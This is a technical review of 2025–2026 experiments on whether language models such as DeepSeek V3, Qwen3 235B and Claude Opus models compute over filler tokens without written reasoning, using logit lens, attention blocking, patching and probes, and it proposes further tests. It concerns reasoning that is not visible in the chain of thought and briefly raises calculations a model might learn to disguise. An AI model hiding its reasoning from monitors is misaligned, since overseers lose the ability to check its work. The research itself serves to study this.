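Brauer and colleagues also used the equations to compare filler with written reasoning. In the example with bec and cad, the model starts from 50, doubles it to 100, subtracts 21 to get 79, doubles that to 158 and subtracts 29 to get 129. They used the logit lens to locate each step in DeepSeek V3 under three conditions, with 500 questions in each.

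Without filler, the steps all appeared at the answer position, with early steps in lower layers and the answer near the top. With 25 dots, they appeared in the same layer order but were spread over the filler positions. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the position where the model wrote it. Computation over filler therefore looked more like the model's ordinary single pass, spread over more positions, than like a hidden chain of thought.

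The evidence for this is a visual comparison on one task, and Brauer and colleagues do not claim to have shown that filler and written reasoning use different algorithms. But the evidence is consistent with the limit on depth, which filler does not remove.

If the steps and their order stay the same with filler, it's unclear why accuracy on the equations nearly doubles. The model may keep the values apart more easily when they don't share a position, as the fainter readings without filler suggest for two-fact addition. It may also spread a hard step over several positions, or repeat a calculation at several positions and combine the results. The lens can't distinguish between these possibilities.

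Brauer and colleagues mostly found the parts of one calculation at the filler positions. On the equations, the value of the middle variable was the highest-ranked number 55 percent of the time. When it wasn't, the top number was usually the next step in the same calculation, and in only 5 percent of those cases was it unrelated to the problem. Under the independent-heuristics hypothesis, where each position runs its own rough rule, we might instead expect many partial guesses about the final answer. The results more directly support the idea that a model divides one computation among positions than the idea that it runs many separate heuristics.

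The logit lens results don't rule out heuristics, because the logit lens is poorly suited to finding them. A range rule of the kind Nikankin and colleagues found, such as "between 150 and 180", promotes about 30 numbers at once and may not rank any of them first. Heuristics could also do the addition itself. The filler positions might hold 74 and 6, and a set of rough rules at the answer position might combine them into 80.

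The copies of each fact are also ambiguous. The lens showed the first atomic number at 12 positions and the second at 16. The model might be recalling the same fact many times and averaging out the errors, which would be similar to Sachan's second guess about filler. Or it might recall the fact once and copy it to the other positions.

Brauer and colleagues chose tasks whose intermediate values are numbers or names because they could check those. The logit lens shows only what the vocabulary can express, so it would miss a calculation that takes place in the attention pattern or in parts of the vector that don't affect token scores. The Jacobian lens has the same limitation, so its agreement with the logit lens doesn't rule out such calculations. A goal or a probability distribution would be harder to recognise than an atomic number. Calculations that a model had learned to disguise would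 be harder still, though none of these tasks gave a model any incentive to disguise them.

The internal evidence also comes from only three models, and the researchers examined Kimi K2.5 on only one task. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro gained more from filler than DeepSeek V3 did on Greenblatt's competition problems, but they are closed models, so outside researchers can't run the lens or the transplants on them.

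## 2026: whether the gain comes from computing on the question

The cache transplants by Brauer and colleagues showed that filler positions in two large models hold information about the question, and that this information affects the answer. But the transplants didn't measure how much of the gain in accuracy comes from that information. Filler also changes the prompt in ways unrelated to the question, and some of those changes might raise accuracy by themselves.

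Vatsal Baherwani, Tom Goldstein and Ashwinee Panda compared 17 kinds of filler in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (July 2026), including a count, Fibonacci numbers, digits of pi, random numbers, the alphabet, animal names, US states, dots and the word "pause" repeated. Each kind used the same sequence for every question, and the researchers cut all the sequences to about the same number of tokens. If only the extra room to compute mattered, all 17 should help about equally.

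They used three tasks with 1,000 problems each. The first was multiplying two four-digit numbers. Without written reasoning, most models can multiply three-digit numbers and none can reliably multiply five-digit ones, so four digits is about the right difficulty. The second task was nested arithmetic modelled on Greenblatt's, and the third was counting the variables that are assigned a value in a short piece of code.

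### Thirteen models

Baherwani and colleagues first gave 13 models ten worked examples and a count from 1 to 100, which takes about 200 tokens. The table gives the results for eight of the models, with changes in percentage points.

| Model | Arithmetic, no filler (%) | Change with filler | Multiplication, no filler (%) | Change with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7 | +30.0 | 65.7 | +7.1 |
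| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | +11.2 | 71.8 | +10.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | +10.7 | 96.0 | +1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5 | +8.7 | 61.0 | +4.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | −1.8 | 70.6 | +7.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 | +0.6 | 77.0 | +5.7 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 | +1.5 | 42.2 | −3.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 11.0 | −1.3 | 69.6 | −0.4 |

None of the seven models with published weights clearly improved on arithmetic, although four gained between 3 and 7 points on multiplication. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that filler helps only if a model already has some ability at the task. That can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek V3.2 gained nothing from filler even though it was better than Sonnet 4.5 at arithmetic without it.

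The largest gain, 30 points for Opus 4.6 on arithmetic, is probably mostly a selection effect. Some models wrote out their reasoning despite the instructions, especially on harder problems, and the researchers discarded those answers. The remaining answers were therefore mostly to easier problems, which raises accuracy even if filler does nothing.

In one setup, 61 percent of Opus 4.5's outputs on arithmetic contained reasoning, and 67 percent of the rest were correct. When the researchers began its reply with "Answer:", the reasoning almost disappeared and accuracy was 57 to 58 percent. Counting only the outputs without reasoning had therefore raised measured accuracy by about ten points.

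The interface for Opus 4.6 doesn't let users write the start of the reply. The reported margins of error roughly indicate how many of its answers were left. For most models, the margins match one standard error on 1,000 answers, calculated as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of n answers that were correct. Opus 4.6 got 91.7 percent right with filler, and the margin was 3.1 points, so n was only about 80, compared with about 400 without filler. The two conditions therefore covered quite different sets of problems. On multiplication, the margins imply that nearly all 1,000 answers remained in both conditions, so the 7-point gain there is more believable.

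The gains for Opus 4.5 don't have this problem, and they depend on where the filler goes. Repeating "pause" after the question raised the model's accuracy on multiplication from 71.8 to 80.7 percent, while putting the same filler before the question raised it only to 73.4 percent, which could be chance. On arithmetic, accuracy rose 6.7 points with filler after the question and fell 1.6 points with filler before it. Removing the mention of filler from the instructions made little difference, as in Greenblatt's tests of the wording.

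### When the same filler helps and hurts

The kind of filler mattered much more for Qwen3 235B. Random numbers and digits of pi lowered its accuracy on multiplication with no worked examples, but raised it with ten examples that also contained the filler. Some of the kinds that helped most without examples lowered accuracy with ten.

The table summarises the results on multiplication with 100 filler tokens. The spread is the standard deviation across the 17 kinds.

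| Worked examples | Average change (points) | Spread (points) | Kinds that helped | Kinds that hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.9 | 5.2 | 12 | 5 |
| 2 | +1.6 | 1.3 | 16 | 1 |
| 10 | +0.8 | 1.2 | 12 | 5 |
| 20 | +0.1 | 1.0 | 9 | 8 |

All 17 kinds of filler provide about the same number of positions, so the number of positions can't explain these differences. Every kind might still help by adding positions, while unfamiliar filler also disrupts the model until it has seen examples. That would explain why random numbers stop being harmful once the model has seen examples of them, but not why other kinds of filler help at first and then hurt after examples.

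Some results were more even. At another filler length, all 17 kinds of filler helped when the prompt contained ten examples, by an average of 2.1 points with a spread of 0.5. Baherwani and colleagues note that we would expect similar gains from every kind if the extra computation itself were responsible. Every kind also helped Qwen3 235B on the variable-counting task. Almost every kind helped Opus 4.5 on multiplication and arithmetic, and none hurt it.

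Filler can also change the format of the answer. The most extreme case was Qwen3.5 397B, which got 90.6 percent of the products right with ten examples and no filler. Fibonacci numbers raised this by 1.5 points, while animal names, fruits and colours lowered it to about zero. With those words as filler, the model produced long outputs instead of short answers. When the researchers mixed animal names with Fibonacci numbers, making a quarter of the filler animal names was enough to produce outputs so long that the server timed out.

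A small gain from filler need not mean that the model computed more, just as a 90-point drop doesn't mean that it had less room to compute. Filler can also raise a model's score by making it break the required format less often. The same Qwen model got 99.3 percent of these problems right without filler when the researchers used it through OpenRouter, so the way a provider runs a model can change its score by more than most of the gains from filler.

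### Filler that cannot attend to the question

An experiment by Baherwani and colleagues provides the strongest evidence against the idea that filler tokens help only by giving the model more room to compute. They gave Qwen3 235B multiplication problems with no worked examples, each followed by a count as filler. They then blocked the filler positions from attending to any earlier text, including the question, but let the answer position attend to everything.

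Accuracy was 57.3 percent without filler, 60.9 percent with ordinary filler and 60.7 percent with blocked filler. The average log-probability of the correct answer rose by 0.63 with ordinary filler and 0.64 with blocked filler, enough to nearly double a probability.

With the block in place, the vectors at the filler positions are the same whether the question is 4,821 × 3,067 or 1,999 × 7,350, so they can't hold a partial product, a guess or the output of a heuristic applied to the question. The gain must come from how these fixed vectors affect the computation at the answer position, or from the change in position.

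Further runs gave similar results. In one, where accuracy without filler was lower, adding the count as filler raised accuracy from 41.8 to 47.2 percent, and accuracy was 48.8 percent when the filler was blocked from all earlier text. In another, with ten examples in the prompt and random numbers as filler, accuracy rose from 64.3 to 66.4 percent, and to 68.4 percent with the block. So the effect also occurs when the prompt includes examples.

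Blocking the filler positions from attending to one another reduced the gain in one run. Accuracy was 42.0 percent without filler, 50.8 percent with filler, and 48.1 percent with filler and the block. Baherwani and colleagues take the drop as a sign that the filler tokens build on each other, but 2.7 points is not far outside what chance could produce on 1,000 problems. They conclude that no single attention pathway accounts for the whole benefit.

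These results are compatible with the cache transplants, which used different models and tasks. DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 may store facts about the question in the filler, while Qwen3 235B gains on multiplication in some other way. Both effects could also occur in one model. The blocking experiment shows that a gain in accuracy isn't enough to establish that a model is computing on the question, even when the filler comes after the question.

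### Patching and probing

Other experiments on Qwen3 235B better support the idea that the model does useful computation at the filler positions. They used the variable-counting task, on which animal names helped a lot as filler and Fibonacci numbers only a little. Baherwani and colleagues ran the model with Fibonacci numbers but, at one of its 94 layers, replaced the vectors at all the filler positions with those from a run with animal names. The table gives the share of the accuracy gap between the two fillers that this recovered.

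| Layer | 0 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery (%) | 95 | 111 | 114 | 79 | 54 | 40 | −13 | −6 |

Baherwani and colleagues conclude that the benefit originates in early layers. But replacing the vectors at the very start of the network is almost the same as putting animal names in the prompt, so we would expect nearly full recovery there whatever the mechanism.

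The benefit of replacing the vectors declines in later layers and is gone by layer 70, where inserted vectors can affect the answer only through the layers above. Most of the information that the tokens after the filler use from it must therefore reach them between about layer 30 and layer 70. Replacing the vector at a single position recovered nothing, so the benefit depends on many positions.

This experiment compared two kinds of filler, not two questions as the cache transplants did. It shows that the vectors matter, but not whether they contain anything about the code in the question. They might just have a fixed property that helps the model answer. Baherwani and colleagues caution that the early vectors may steer later computation without holding any intermediate result.

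The order of the extra tokens also mattered. When 50 tokens of animal names came before 50 of Fibonacci numbers, the model kept most of the gain from animal names alone. When the Fibonacci numbers came first, it did worse than with Fibonacci numbers alone. If each position computed something separately and the model added up the results, we would expect the order to matter less.

The probing experiment tested for information about the answer. Researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the correct count from the average of the model's internal vectors across the filler. Guessing would have been right 20 percent of the time. At layer 75, the probe was right 70 percent of the time with animal names as filler and 55 percent with Fibonacci numbers. A probe on the prompt without filler reached 56 percent.

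The vectors at the animal names therefore carry information about the particular question, and more of it than the vectors at the Fibonacci numbers. But a probe can find information that the model never uses. The probe may also have learned to estimate the count itself, from details of the code that reached the filler positions. Transplanting vectors between questions, as in the DeepSeek V3 experiments, could settle this.

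### Shifts in activations

In *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025) put a row of identical symbols, such as slashes, between the general instructions and the question. The models could not use these added tokens to compute on the question, because the tokens came before it. The models then wrote out their reasoning as usual, so this was not a test of no-CoT accuracy.

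All six models they tested did slightly better with the symbols on two sets of maths problems, Math-500 and AIME 2024. Shi and colleagues trace the effect to the first layer. The symbols take some attention weight away from the real words. The symbols are also identical, so their value vectors are nearly the same. The attention output at a word in the question changes from a to approximately

λa + s

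where λ is slightly less than one and s is a fixed shift. Suppose 55 slashes each receive a weight of 0.002, or 0.11 in total. The contribution of the real words then shrinks to 89 percent of what it was, and the slashes add 0.11 times their shared value vector.

This altered vector enters the feedforward network and changes how strongly the neurons respond. Shi and colleagues found that fewer activations were close to zero and more were large. Digits, operators and conjunctions had the most activations near zero on Math-500. The researchers suggest that the model underuses these tokens and reasons better when the shift strengthens them.

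To test this, they left out the symbols and changed the activations directly. In the first layer, their method pushes activations near zero further from zero by random amounts. The table compares the two methods, with accuracy in percent.

| Model | Problems | Unchanged | Symbols added | Activations pushed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Math-500 | 72.4 | 75.0 | 73.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | AIME 2024 | 23.3 | 24.4 | 25.6 |
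| Llama 3.1 8B | Math-500 | 43.0 | 44.9 | 45.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AIME 2024 | 11.1 | 13.3 | 13.3 |

Gains of this size are therefore possible without extra positions. But two changes can raise accuracy by similar amounts and still work in different ways. The gains are also small, and AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. Shi and colleagues also used different settings for different models and problem sets, and chose the best-performing length for each kind of symbol. With so many settings to choose from, some would improve the score by luck.

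The effect also depended on which symbols were used, how many there were, and where they were placed. Slashes raised the smallest Qwen model's accuracy on Math-500 from 63.6 to 66.8 percent, but question marks lowered it to 58.2 percent. Too many symbols lowered accuracy sharply. Symbols at the very beginning of the prompt lowered the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy, and symbols at the end reduced it to zero because the model just repeated them.

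The same mechanism can't fully explain gains from filler placed after the question, because that filler doesn't change the vectors at the question's positions. It could still shift the attention output at the answer position, which is one way the blocked filler in Qwen3 235B might have helped. If the mechanism in Shi and colleagues explained Opus 4.5's gains, filler before the question should have helped too.

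### Attention sinks and distance

Baherwani and colleagues suggest that the gain from blocked filler could come from a redistribution of attention or from an effect of position. They did not test which was responsible.

Filler tokens could change attention by acting as attention sinks. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes one view in which a sink is a null position that an attention head uses when nothing in the text is relevant, and another in which it is a staging area where the model stores information to collect later. Only the null position would explain a gain from filler that has no information about the question, because a head could attend to it and avoid adding something irrelevant to the answer position's vector.

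*One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes an extra token that helps by serving as a sink. The paper is about diffusion language models, which fill in many positions over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. The sink moves around in these models, and adding a special token as a stable sink consistently improved performance. Ordinary language models usually have a stable sink already, at the first token, so they have less to gain from adding one.

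A single sink can absorb any amount of attention, so extra sinks don't easily explain why GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on competition maths kept rising with hundreds of filler tokens. An extra sink could more easily explain a gain of a few points from a handful of tokens.

Some evidence suggests that models also use tokens with little meaning as a staging area in ordinary prompts. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) studied how a suggestion that the author is in the wrong changes a model's output. The tokens that mattered most were largely spaces, punctuation and words from the question. In one example, replacing the vectors at those tokens in a small Gemma model moved its output towards what it would have written without the suggestion. The replacement covered the question and the punctuation together, so it doesn't show what the punctuation alone contributed.

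The other possible source of the gain is the change in position. Many current models use rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key vector by an amount that depends on its position. *Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the rotated parts of a query and a key then produce a score that depends on the distance between the two tokens. Adding a hundred filler tokens moves the answer a hundred positions further from the question, which could change which parts of the question the answer position attends to.

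Changing tokens' position numbers has little effect if the distances between tokens stay the same. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) tested shifts of up to 1,024 positions that commonly occur when companies run models, including shifts of the whole prompt. Across 21 models with rotary or other distance-based encodings, only 40 of 948,000 answers changed. But filler between the question and the answer increases the distance between them, so these results don't rule out an effect from the added distance.

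They do affect how we should interpret the tests with filler before the question. The model can't use that filler to compute on the question, and the filler also leaves the distance from the question to the answer unchanged. When it fails to help, as it did for Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3, either fact could be the reason. Distance can't explain every result, though. Random numbers and a count of the same length create the same distance, yet they had different effects on Qwen3 235B. A fixed change in distance also wouldn't explain why a transplant from another question moves the model towards that question's answer.

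### Training a model to use filler

If Qwen3 235B can compute at filler positions but rarely does, training might make it do so more often. Baherwani and colleagues trained it with reinforcement learning, which strengthens outputs that earn a reward. The model saw ten examples with various kinds of filler, wrote filler of its own choice and then answered. Only correct answers earned a reward. The training applied directly only to the answer tokens, but it could still change the vectors at the filler positions, since the answer depends on them.

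The model soon settled on a few kinds of filler for multiplication, mainly the NATO alphabet ("alpha, bravo, charlie"), colours and fruits, but the kinds it used most for arithmetic kept changing late into training. Its multiplication accuracy with no examples and no filler also rose from 42.0 to 66.5 percent, close to what it had achieved with ten examples before training.

But it did not learn to benefit from filler. On 10,000 problems after training, it got 73.2 percent right without filler, 73.6 percent with random numbers supplied as filler, and 73.3 percent with random numbers it wrote itself. Neither difference was significant. Reinforcement learning therefore did no better at teaching the model to use filler than finetuning on filler sequences from Opus 4.5.

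Training raised pass@8, the share of problems for which at least one of eight sampled answers is correct, but barely raised pass@1, the accuracy of a single answer. Baherwani and colleagues speculate that filler lets the model explore several candidate answers within one forward pass, using the filler positions as a workspace. This is close to the independent-heuristics hypothesis if different heuristics produce the different candidates. However, they say they have no direct evidence that the residual stream represents several candidates at once, and that more varied answers across samples are enough to explain the result.

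Suppose one model always solves the first of two problems and never the second, while another solves each problem half the time. Both have a pass@1 of 50 percent. The first model's pass@8 is also 50 percent, but the second's is 99.6 percent, since the chance of eight failures in a row is 0.5⁸, or 0.4 percent. The second model's answers vary more from one sample to the next, but it may still compute only one answer at a time. Shi and colleagues found more varied outputs and a higher pass@3 after pushing activations away from zero, with no filler in the prompt.

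If filler let the model combine many independent guesses by voting, we would expect pass@1 to rise too. A model that held several candidates and picked one at random could produce the observed pattern, but so could any model whose training made its answers more varied.

The training method itself may have had that effect. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that ordinary reinforcement learning lowers pass@k because it gives too little weight to hard problems. The paper introduces a method, which Baherwani and colleagues used, that subtracts the average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by that average. They sampled 32 answers to each problem. If 16 were correct, each correct answer got a weight of (1 − 1/2) / (1/2) = 1. If only one was correct, it got a weight of (1 − 1/32) / (1/32) = 31. This weighting encourages the model to solve hard problems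 at least occasionally, which could raise pass@8 even if the filler contributed nothing.

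## Experiments that would test for independent heuristics

There are at least five possible explanations for a gain from filler or problem repeats:

- The model divides one computation among the positions. To add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, it might recall 74 at some positions and 6 at others.
- The model repeats one noisy computation at many positions and averages the results.
- The model applies different heuristics at different positions, as in the independent-heuristics hypothesis. One position might supply the last digit of a product and another its rough size.
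- The model benefits from reading the question again.
- The added text helps in a way unrelated to the question, for example by redirecting attention or changing the format of the answer.

Re-reading is an obvious explanation for gains from problem repeats. Leviathan and colleagues point out that reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning often learn to repeat parts of the user's request. Re-reading might also explain some gains from filler dots. A commenter on *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* suggested that a model might copy a fact such as "red = 1/5" from the question to a filler position, which would have much the same effect as re-reading the problem.

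Recalling a single fact does not obviously divide into parts. Gekhman and Herzig (2026), in *Thinking to recall*, describe a test of such recall, with questions such as when Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. The researchers let Gemini 2.5 Flash write out its reasoning, replaced the reasoning with "Let me think" repeated to the same length, and had the model answer. It recalled substantially more facts than with reasoning switched off, but fewer than with its real reasoning. The full paper, *Thinking to Recall* (2026), adds that the benefit did not rise steadily with the filler's length.

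Repeated attempts at recall could explain this gain, as could several weak mechanisms that each support the right fact. But the comparison also switched reasoning on, which might improve answers without any filler. Keeping reasoning on and starting from an empty trace would remove that difference. The comparison also used pass@k, which rises if answers simply become more varied.

The table gives each account's simplest prediction for more controlled experiments. A model could use several of these methods at once, so real results may be mixed.

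| What to measure | One computation divided | One computation repeated | Different heuristics | Re-reading | Unrelated effects | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain when filler can't attend to the question | Gone | Gone | Gone | Gone | Unchanged | Tested on Qwen3 235B |
| Gain when filler tokens can't attend to one another | Smaller if parts depend on each other | Unchanged | Unchanged | Mostly unchanged | Unclear | Tested on Qwen3 235B |
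| Effect of removing a block of positions | One partial result disappears | Accuracy falls slightly | One kind of error increases | Some details go missing | Same for every question | Partly tested on DeepSeek V3 |
| Filler needed for more parallel parts | Rises in proportion | Rises slowly | Follows the number of rules | Little change | No change | Partly tested on a small trained model |
| Heuristic neurons at filler positions | Respond to partial results | Same at every position | Different at each position | Respond to the question's wording | Unrelated to the question | Proposal |
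| Answers from different parts of the cache | Incomplete | Similar, with varying errors | Different partial answers | Similar | Identical | Proposal |
| Error as the model reads more positions | Drops once all parts are present | Follows the averaging formula | Can fall below the formula | Drops early, then levels off | No fixed pattern | Proposal |

### Counting the answers that change

Each of these experiments depends on measuring small differences in accuracy. Suppose a model answers 45 percent of 1,000 problems correctly without filler. If adding filler turns 90 wrong answers right and 60 right answers wrong, accuracy rises to 48 percent.

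McNemar's test ignores the 850 problems on which the outcome stayed the same. If filler had no effect, each of the 150 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and the difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of √150, or about 12.2. The actual difference is 30, which gives

z = (90 − 60) / √(90 + 60) = 2.45

and a p-value of about 0.014.

If we instead treat 45 and 48 percent as results from two separate samples, the standard error of the difference is

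√(0.45 × 0.55/1,000 + 0.48 × 0.52/1,000) = 0.0223

or 2.23 points. Then z is only 1.35 and p is about 0.18. This calculation allows for the chance that one sample contained easier problems, which can't happen when both conditions use the same problems. The paired t-tests that Greenblatt used give almost the same result as McNemar's test here.

If the model samples its answers at random, as in the experiments by Baherwani and colleagues, some answers would change between runs even without filler. Running the condition without filler twice would show how many of the 150 changes are due to sampling.

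For a test at the 5 percent level with an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, the number of problems needed is roughly

N ≈ 7.84 × D / δ²

where δ is the difference in accuracy and D is the share of problems whose outcome changes. Suppose blocking attention halves a five-point gain. Then δ is 0.025, and if D is 0.15, the test needs about 1,900 problems. DeepSeek V3 gained 30 points on the systems of equations. Detecting the loss of half that gain would take only about 100 problems, even if D were 0.30. The equations are therefore a much better starting point than a task with a small gain.

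Testing many kinds of filler also raises the risk of a false positive. With 17 independent comparisons at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁷, or 58 percent. An experimenter can avoid this by choosing the filler and its length on one set of problems and running the test on another.

### Blocking attention

Four of the five accounts require information from the question to reach the added positions, so blocking attention from those positions to the question separates these four accounts from effects unrelated to the question.

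In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Qwen3 235B kept its gain on multiplication when the filler couldn't attend to any earlier text. The researchers also tried blocking only the final question:

| Prompt and filler | No filler (%) | Ordinary filler (%) | Filler blocked from the question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worked examples, count | 42.1 | 50.4 | 49.5 |
| Ten worked examples, random numbers | 63.9 | 67.0 | 67.5 |

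If only the question is blocked from the filler's attention, information about the question could still reach the filler through any tokens between them, because those tokens can attend to the question. Blocking all earlier text prevents this, so an effect unrelated to the question still seems to explain most of Qwen3 235B's gain in these runs.

A proposed follow-up would use DeepSeek V3 on the systems of equations, where there is better evidence that filler positions contain results. It would run the same problems under four conditions: ordinary filler, filler that cannot attend to any text that contains the question or could pass it on, filler tokens that cannot attend to one another, and both restrictions together. Each filler position should still be able to attend to itself and to the first token of the prompt. Otherwise, attention might be forced onto unsuitable tokens, and the resulting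 disruption could be mistaken for a loss of useful computation.

Blocking attention between the extra positions should leave most of the gain intact if they make separate estimates or apply separate heuristics, and should shrink it if some positions use results from others. This test could not distinguish averaging estimates from applying independent heuristics, because the positions work independently in both cases.

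Problem repeats need a different test, since a second copy contains the question even if it can't attend to the first. An experimenter could give the model two copies of the problem and block the second from attending to the first. This would keep the words but remove the re-reading, because the model would process the second copy as if it were seeing the problem for the first time. If most of the gain disappeared, re-reading would be the likely cause. If the gain remained, the extra positions or the shorter distance from the question to the answer might explain it. Baherwani and colleagues did not test problem repeats, but describe them as a natural extension of their work.

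### Copying the problem into the filler

Sachan's warning about replacing the vectors at filler positions applies to several of these experiments and to the cache transplants in *Reading Between the Dots*. Accuracy could fall just because the model copied the problem into the filler and solved it there, even if it could have done as well without filler.

A proposed control compares three runs on the same problems: one without filler, one with ordinary filler, and one in which the filler can't attend to the question or to any text that has attended to it. This blocked filler keeps the prompt as long as ordinary filler does and, unlike filler from another question, adds no wrong details. The percentages below are invented to show three possible outcomes.

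| What the filler does | No filler | Blocked filler | Ordinary filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds useful work on the question | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Takes over work the model can do elsewhere | 30 | 15 | 30 |
| Helps in a way unrelated to the question | 30 | 60 | 60 |

The middle row is Sachan's case. The model relies on the filler, so blocking it lowers accuracy, but ordinary filler leaves accuracy no higher than before. Comparing only the two filler conditions would make this look like a 15-point benefit.

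Qwen3 235B's results on multiplication without worked examples fit the bottom row. Measuring DeepSeek V3's accuracy on the equations with blocked filler would show how much of the 30-point gain depends on access to the question.

If a model scored 30 percent without filler, 60 percent with ordinary filler and 15 percent with blocked filler, it would be both moving work to the filler and gaining from it. We should count only the 30-point improvement over no filler as a gain, not the 45-point difference between the two kinds of filler.

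A second proposed control tests whether the filler contains copied details or a finished result. In one of the equation problems, bec = 50, cad = 2bec − 21 = 79, and the question asks for 2cad − 29, which is 129. The experimenter would write another problem with different details but the same value of cad, such as bec = 45 and cad = 2bec − 11 = 79, and transplant its filler into the first problem.

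If the filler positions supply only the result, 79, the transplant should do little harm. If they supply copied details, those details conflict with the ones in the question. The model might combine 45 from the filler with −21 from the question, which would make cad 69 and the answer 109. Combining 50 with −11 would make cad 89 and the answer 149. An increase in these errors would be evidence of copying.

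### Removing blocks of positions

Once a test with blocked filler has shown that a model gains from working on the question, removing parts of the filler can show how the model divides that work. In this proposed test, the experimenter would use 48 dots, split into eight groups of six. After running the model normally, they would replace one group's stored keys and values with those from a run with blocked filler, then let the model answer. They would repeat this for every group and for random sets of two, four and six groups.

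If the model averages many estimates, accuracy should depend mainly on how many blocks remain. If it splits one computation across the blocks, removing the positions that supply carbon's atomic number should leave tungsten's available but make the sum much harder to compute. If it uses independent heuristics, removing different blocks should affect different aspects of the answer. Removing one might produce 83 instead of 80, which is about the right size but has the wrong last digit, while removing another might produce 90, where only the tens digit is wrong.

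The transplants by Brauer and colleagues come closest to this test. Twelve of 53 positions accounted for most of the effect of changing the first atomic number, which is hard to reconcile with identical estimates spread evenly over the filler. Raising the threshold for marking a position from 15 percent of examples to 20 or 30 percent left fewer marked positions and weakened the localisation, which suggests that each fact is spread over several positions.

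Removing one block might have no visible effect even if the model divides the computation, because copies in other blocks could take its place. The experiment therefore also needs to remove larger sets. The effects of separate sets don't simply add up to their combined effect. In these transplants, the separate effects of the 12 positions and the remaining 41 summed to more than the effect of all 53 together.

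### More parts at the same depth

If filler provides room for separate pieces of work, a task with more pieces should need more filler. This is hard to test because the experiment must add pieces without adding serial steps or making each piece harder. A version of the divisor search in *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* could meet these conditions.

In this proposed version, every prompt starts with the same list of 32 candidate divisors, followed by how many of them to consider, counting from the start, and then two numbers. The model has to give the largest of those candidates that divides both numbers. Suppose the list starts 6, 7, 8, 9, 11, 12, 13, 14 and the numbers are 462 and 1,078. The answer is 7 if the model has to consider the first four candidates and 14 if it has to consider the first eight. Because the two numbers come last, the model can't test the candidates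 while it reads the list.

The experimenter would use 4, 8, 16 and 32 candidates, with filler from zero to 128 tokens. They would correct for guessing, since a random choice is right 1 time in 4 with four candidates and 1 time in 32 with all 32. For each number of candidates, they would find the shortest filler that gives 90 percent of the largest gain.

If the model tests each candidate at a separate position, it should need about eight times as much filler for eight times as many candidates. The increase could be smaller if the question and answer positions do some of the tests. If each position instead makes a noisy attempt at the whole search, the amount of filler needed should depend mainly on the noise and rise more slowly with the number of candidates.

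If the model uses independent heuristics, the number of different rules should matter more than the number of candidate divisors. A number's last two digits show whether it is divisible by 10, 20, 25 or 50, whereas 7, 11, 13 and 17 each need a separate test. An experimenter could compare the model's performance on these two kinds of list, choosing numbers on which it is equally accurate when it tests one candidate at a time. The task is unsuitable if the model can't reliably test even one candidate without written reasoning.

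The 3SUM experiments are the closest existing evidence. A small transformer needed about 110 dots for a task with 91 pairs, but it had first been trained on a list of all the pair sums. The result doesn't show how the amount of filler needed would change in a pretrained model.

In a related experiment, Baherwani and colleagues gave models a second task. The system prompt told Claude Opus 4.5 to multiply two four-digit numbers, but to answer "N/A" if the product met a hidden condition. The easiest condition was an odd product, which depends only on the last digits of the two factors. Filler raised the share of odd products for which Opus correctly answered "N/A" from 33.5 to 44.5 percent, without lowering its accuracy on the other problems. On two harder conditions, the gains were about one percentage point and not significant.

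This could be because filler gave the model more room to apply a simple rule alongside the multiplication, or because it made the model follow the instruction more reliably. For Qwen3 235B, filler raised the figure for odd products from 0 to 98.8 percent, but accuracy on the other problems fell substantially. Baherwani and colleagues suspect that the model used a shortcut at the expense of multiplication. A version of the experiment with one, two or four equally easy rules would show whether the model needs more filler when it has more rules to apply.

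### Following known heuristic neurons

A more direct test would look for known heuristics at the filler positions. Nikankin and colleagues identified many heuristic neurons in Llama3-8B, but the test also needs a task on which filler improves the model's performance. If filler doesn't improve Llama3-8B's arithmetic, the experimenter would have to repeat the search for heuristic neurons in a model whose arithmetic does improve.

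The proposed experiment has four steps:

1. Find neurons that affect arithmetic answers without filler, and match them to rules on one set of problems. Check the matches on another set.
2. Run new problems with filler. At every filler position, compare each neuron's average activation on problems where its rule applies with its average on problems where it doesn't.
3. Divide the problems into two random halves and compare the pattern of active heuristics between positions and between halves.
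4. Switch off the neurons for one kind of rule at selected positions, and see which errors increase.

Comparing the two halves shows how much of the difference between positions is noise. Suppose the pattern at one position correlates at 0.9 between halves. If patterns at different positions also correlate at about 0.9, the model is applying the same heuristics at every position, as averaging would require. A correlation of 0.2 would show that the model applies different heuristics at different positions.

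The independent-heuristics hypothesis requires many neurons that each narrow down the final answer, acting at different positions without relying on one another's results. When a model adds the atomic numbers of tungsten (74) and carbon (6), for example, a neuron that responds to sums between 70 and 90 narrows down the answer, but one that responds when the first number is 74 could be part of a divided computation. Finding different patterns at different positions would therefore not be enough to establish independent heuristics, because a divided computation could produce them too.

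The fourth step tests whether the heuristic neurons active at filler positions affect the answer. They might not, since all positions share the same weights and a neuron could become active at a filler position without contributing anything. If last-digit neurons act mainly in one block of filler, switching them off there should cause more errors in the last digit. Switching off range neurons in that block, or the same number of random neurons, should increase those errors much less.

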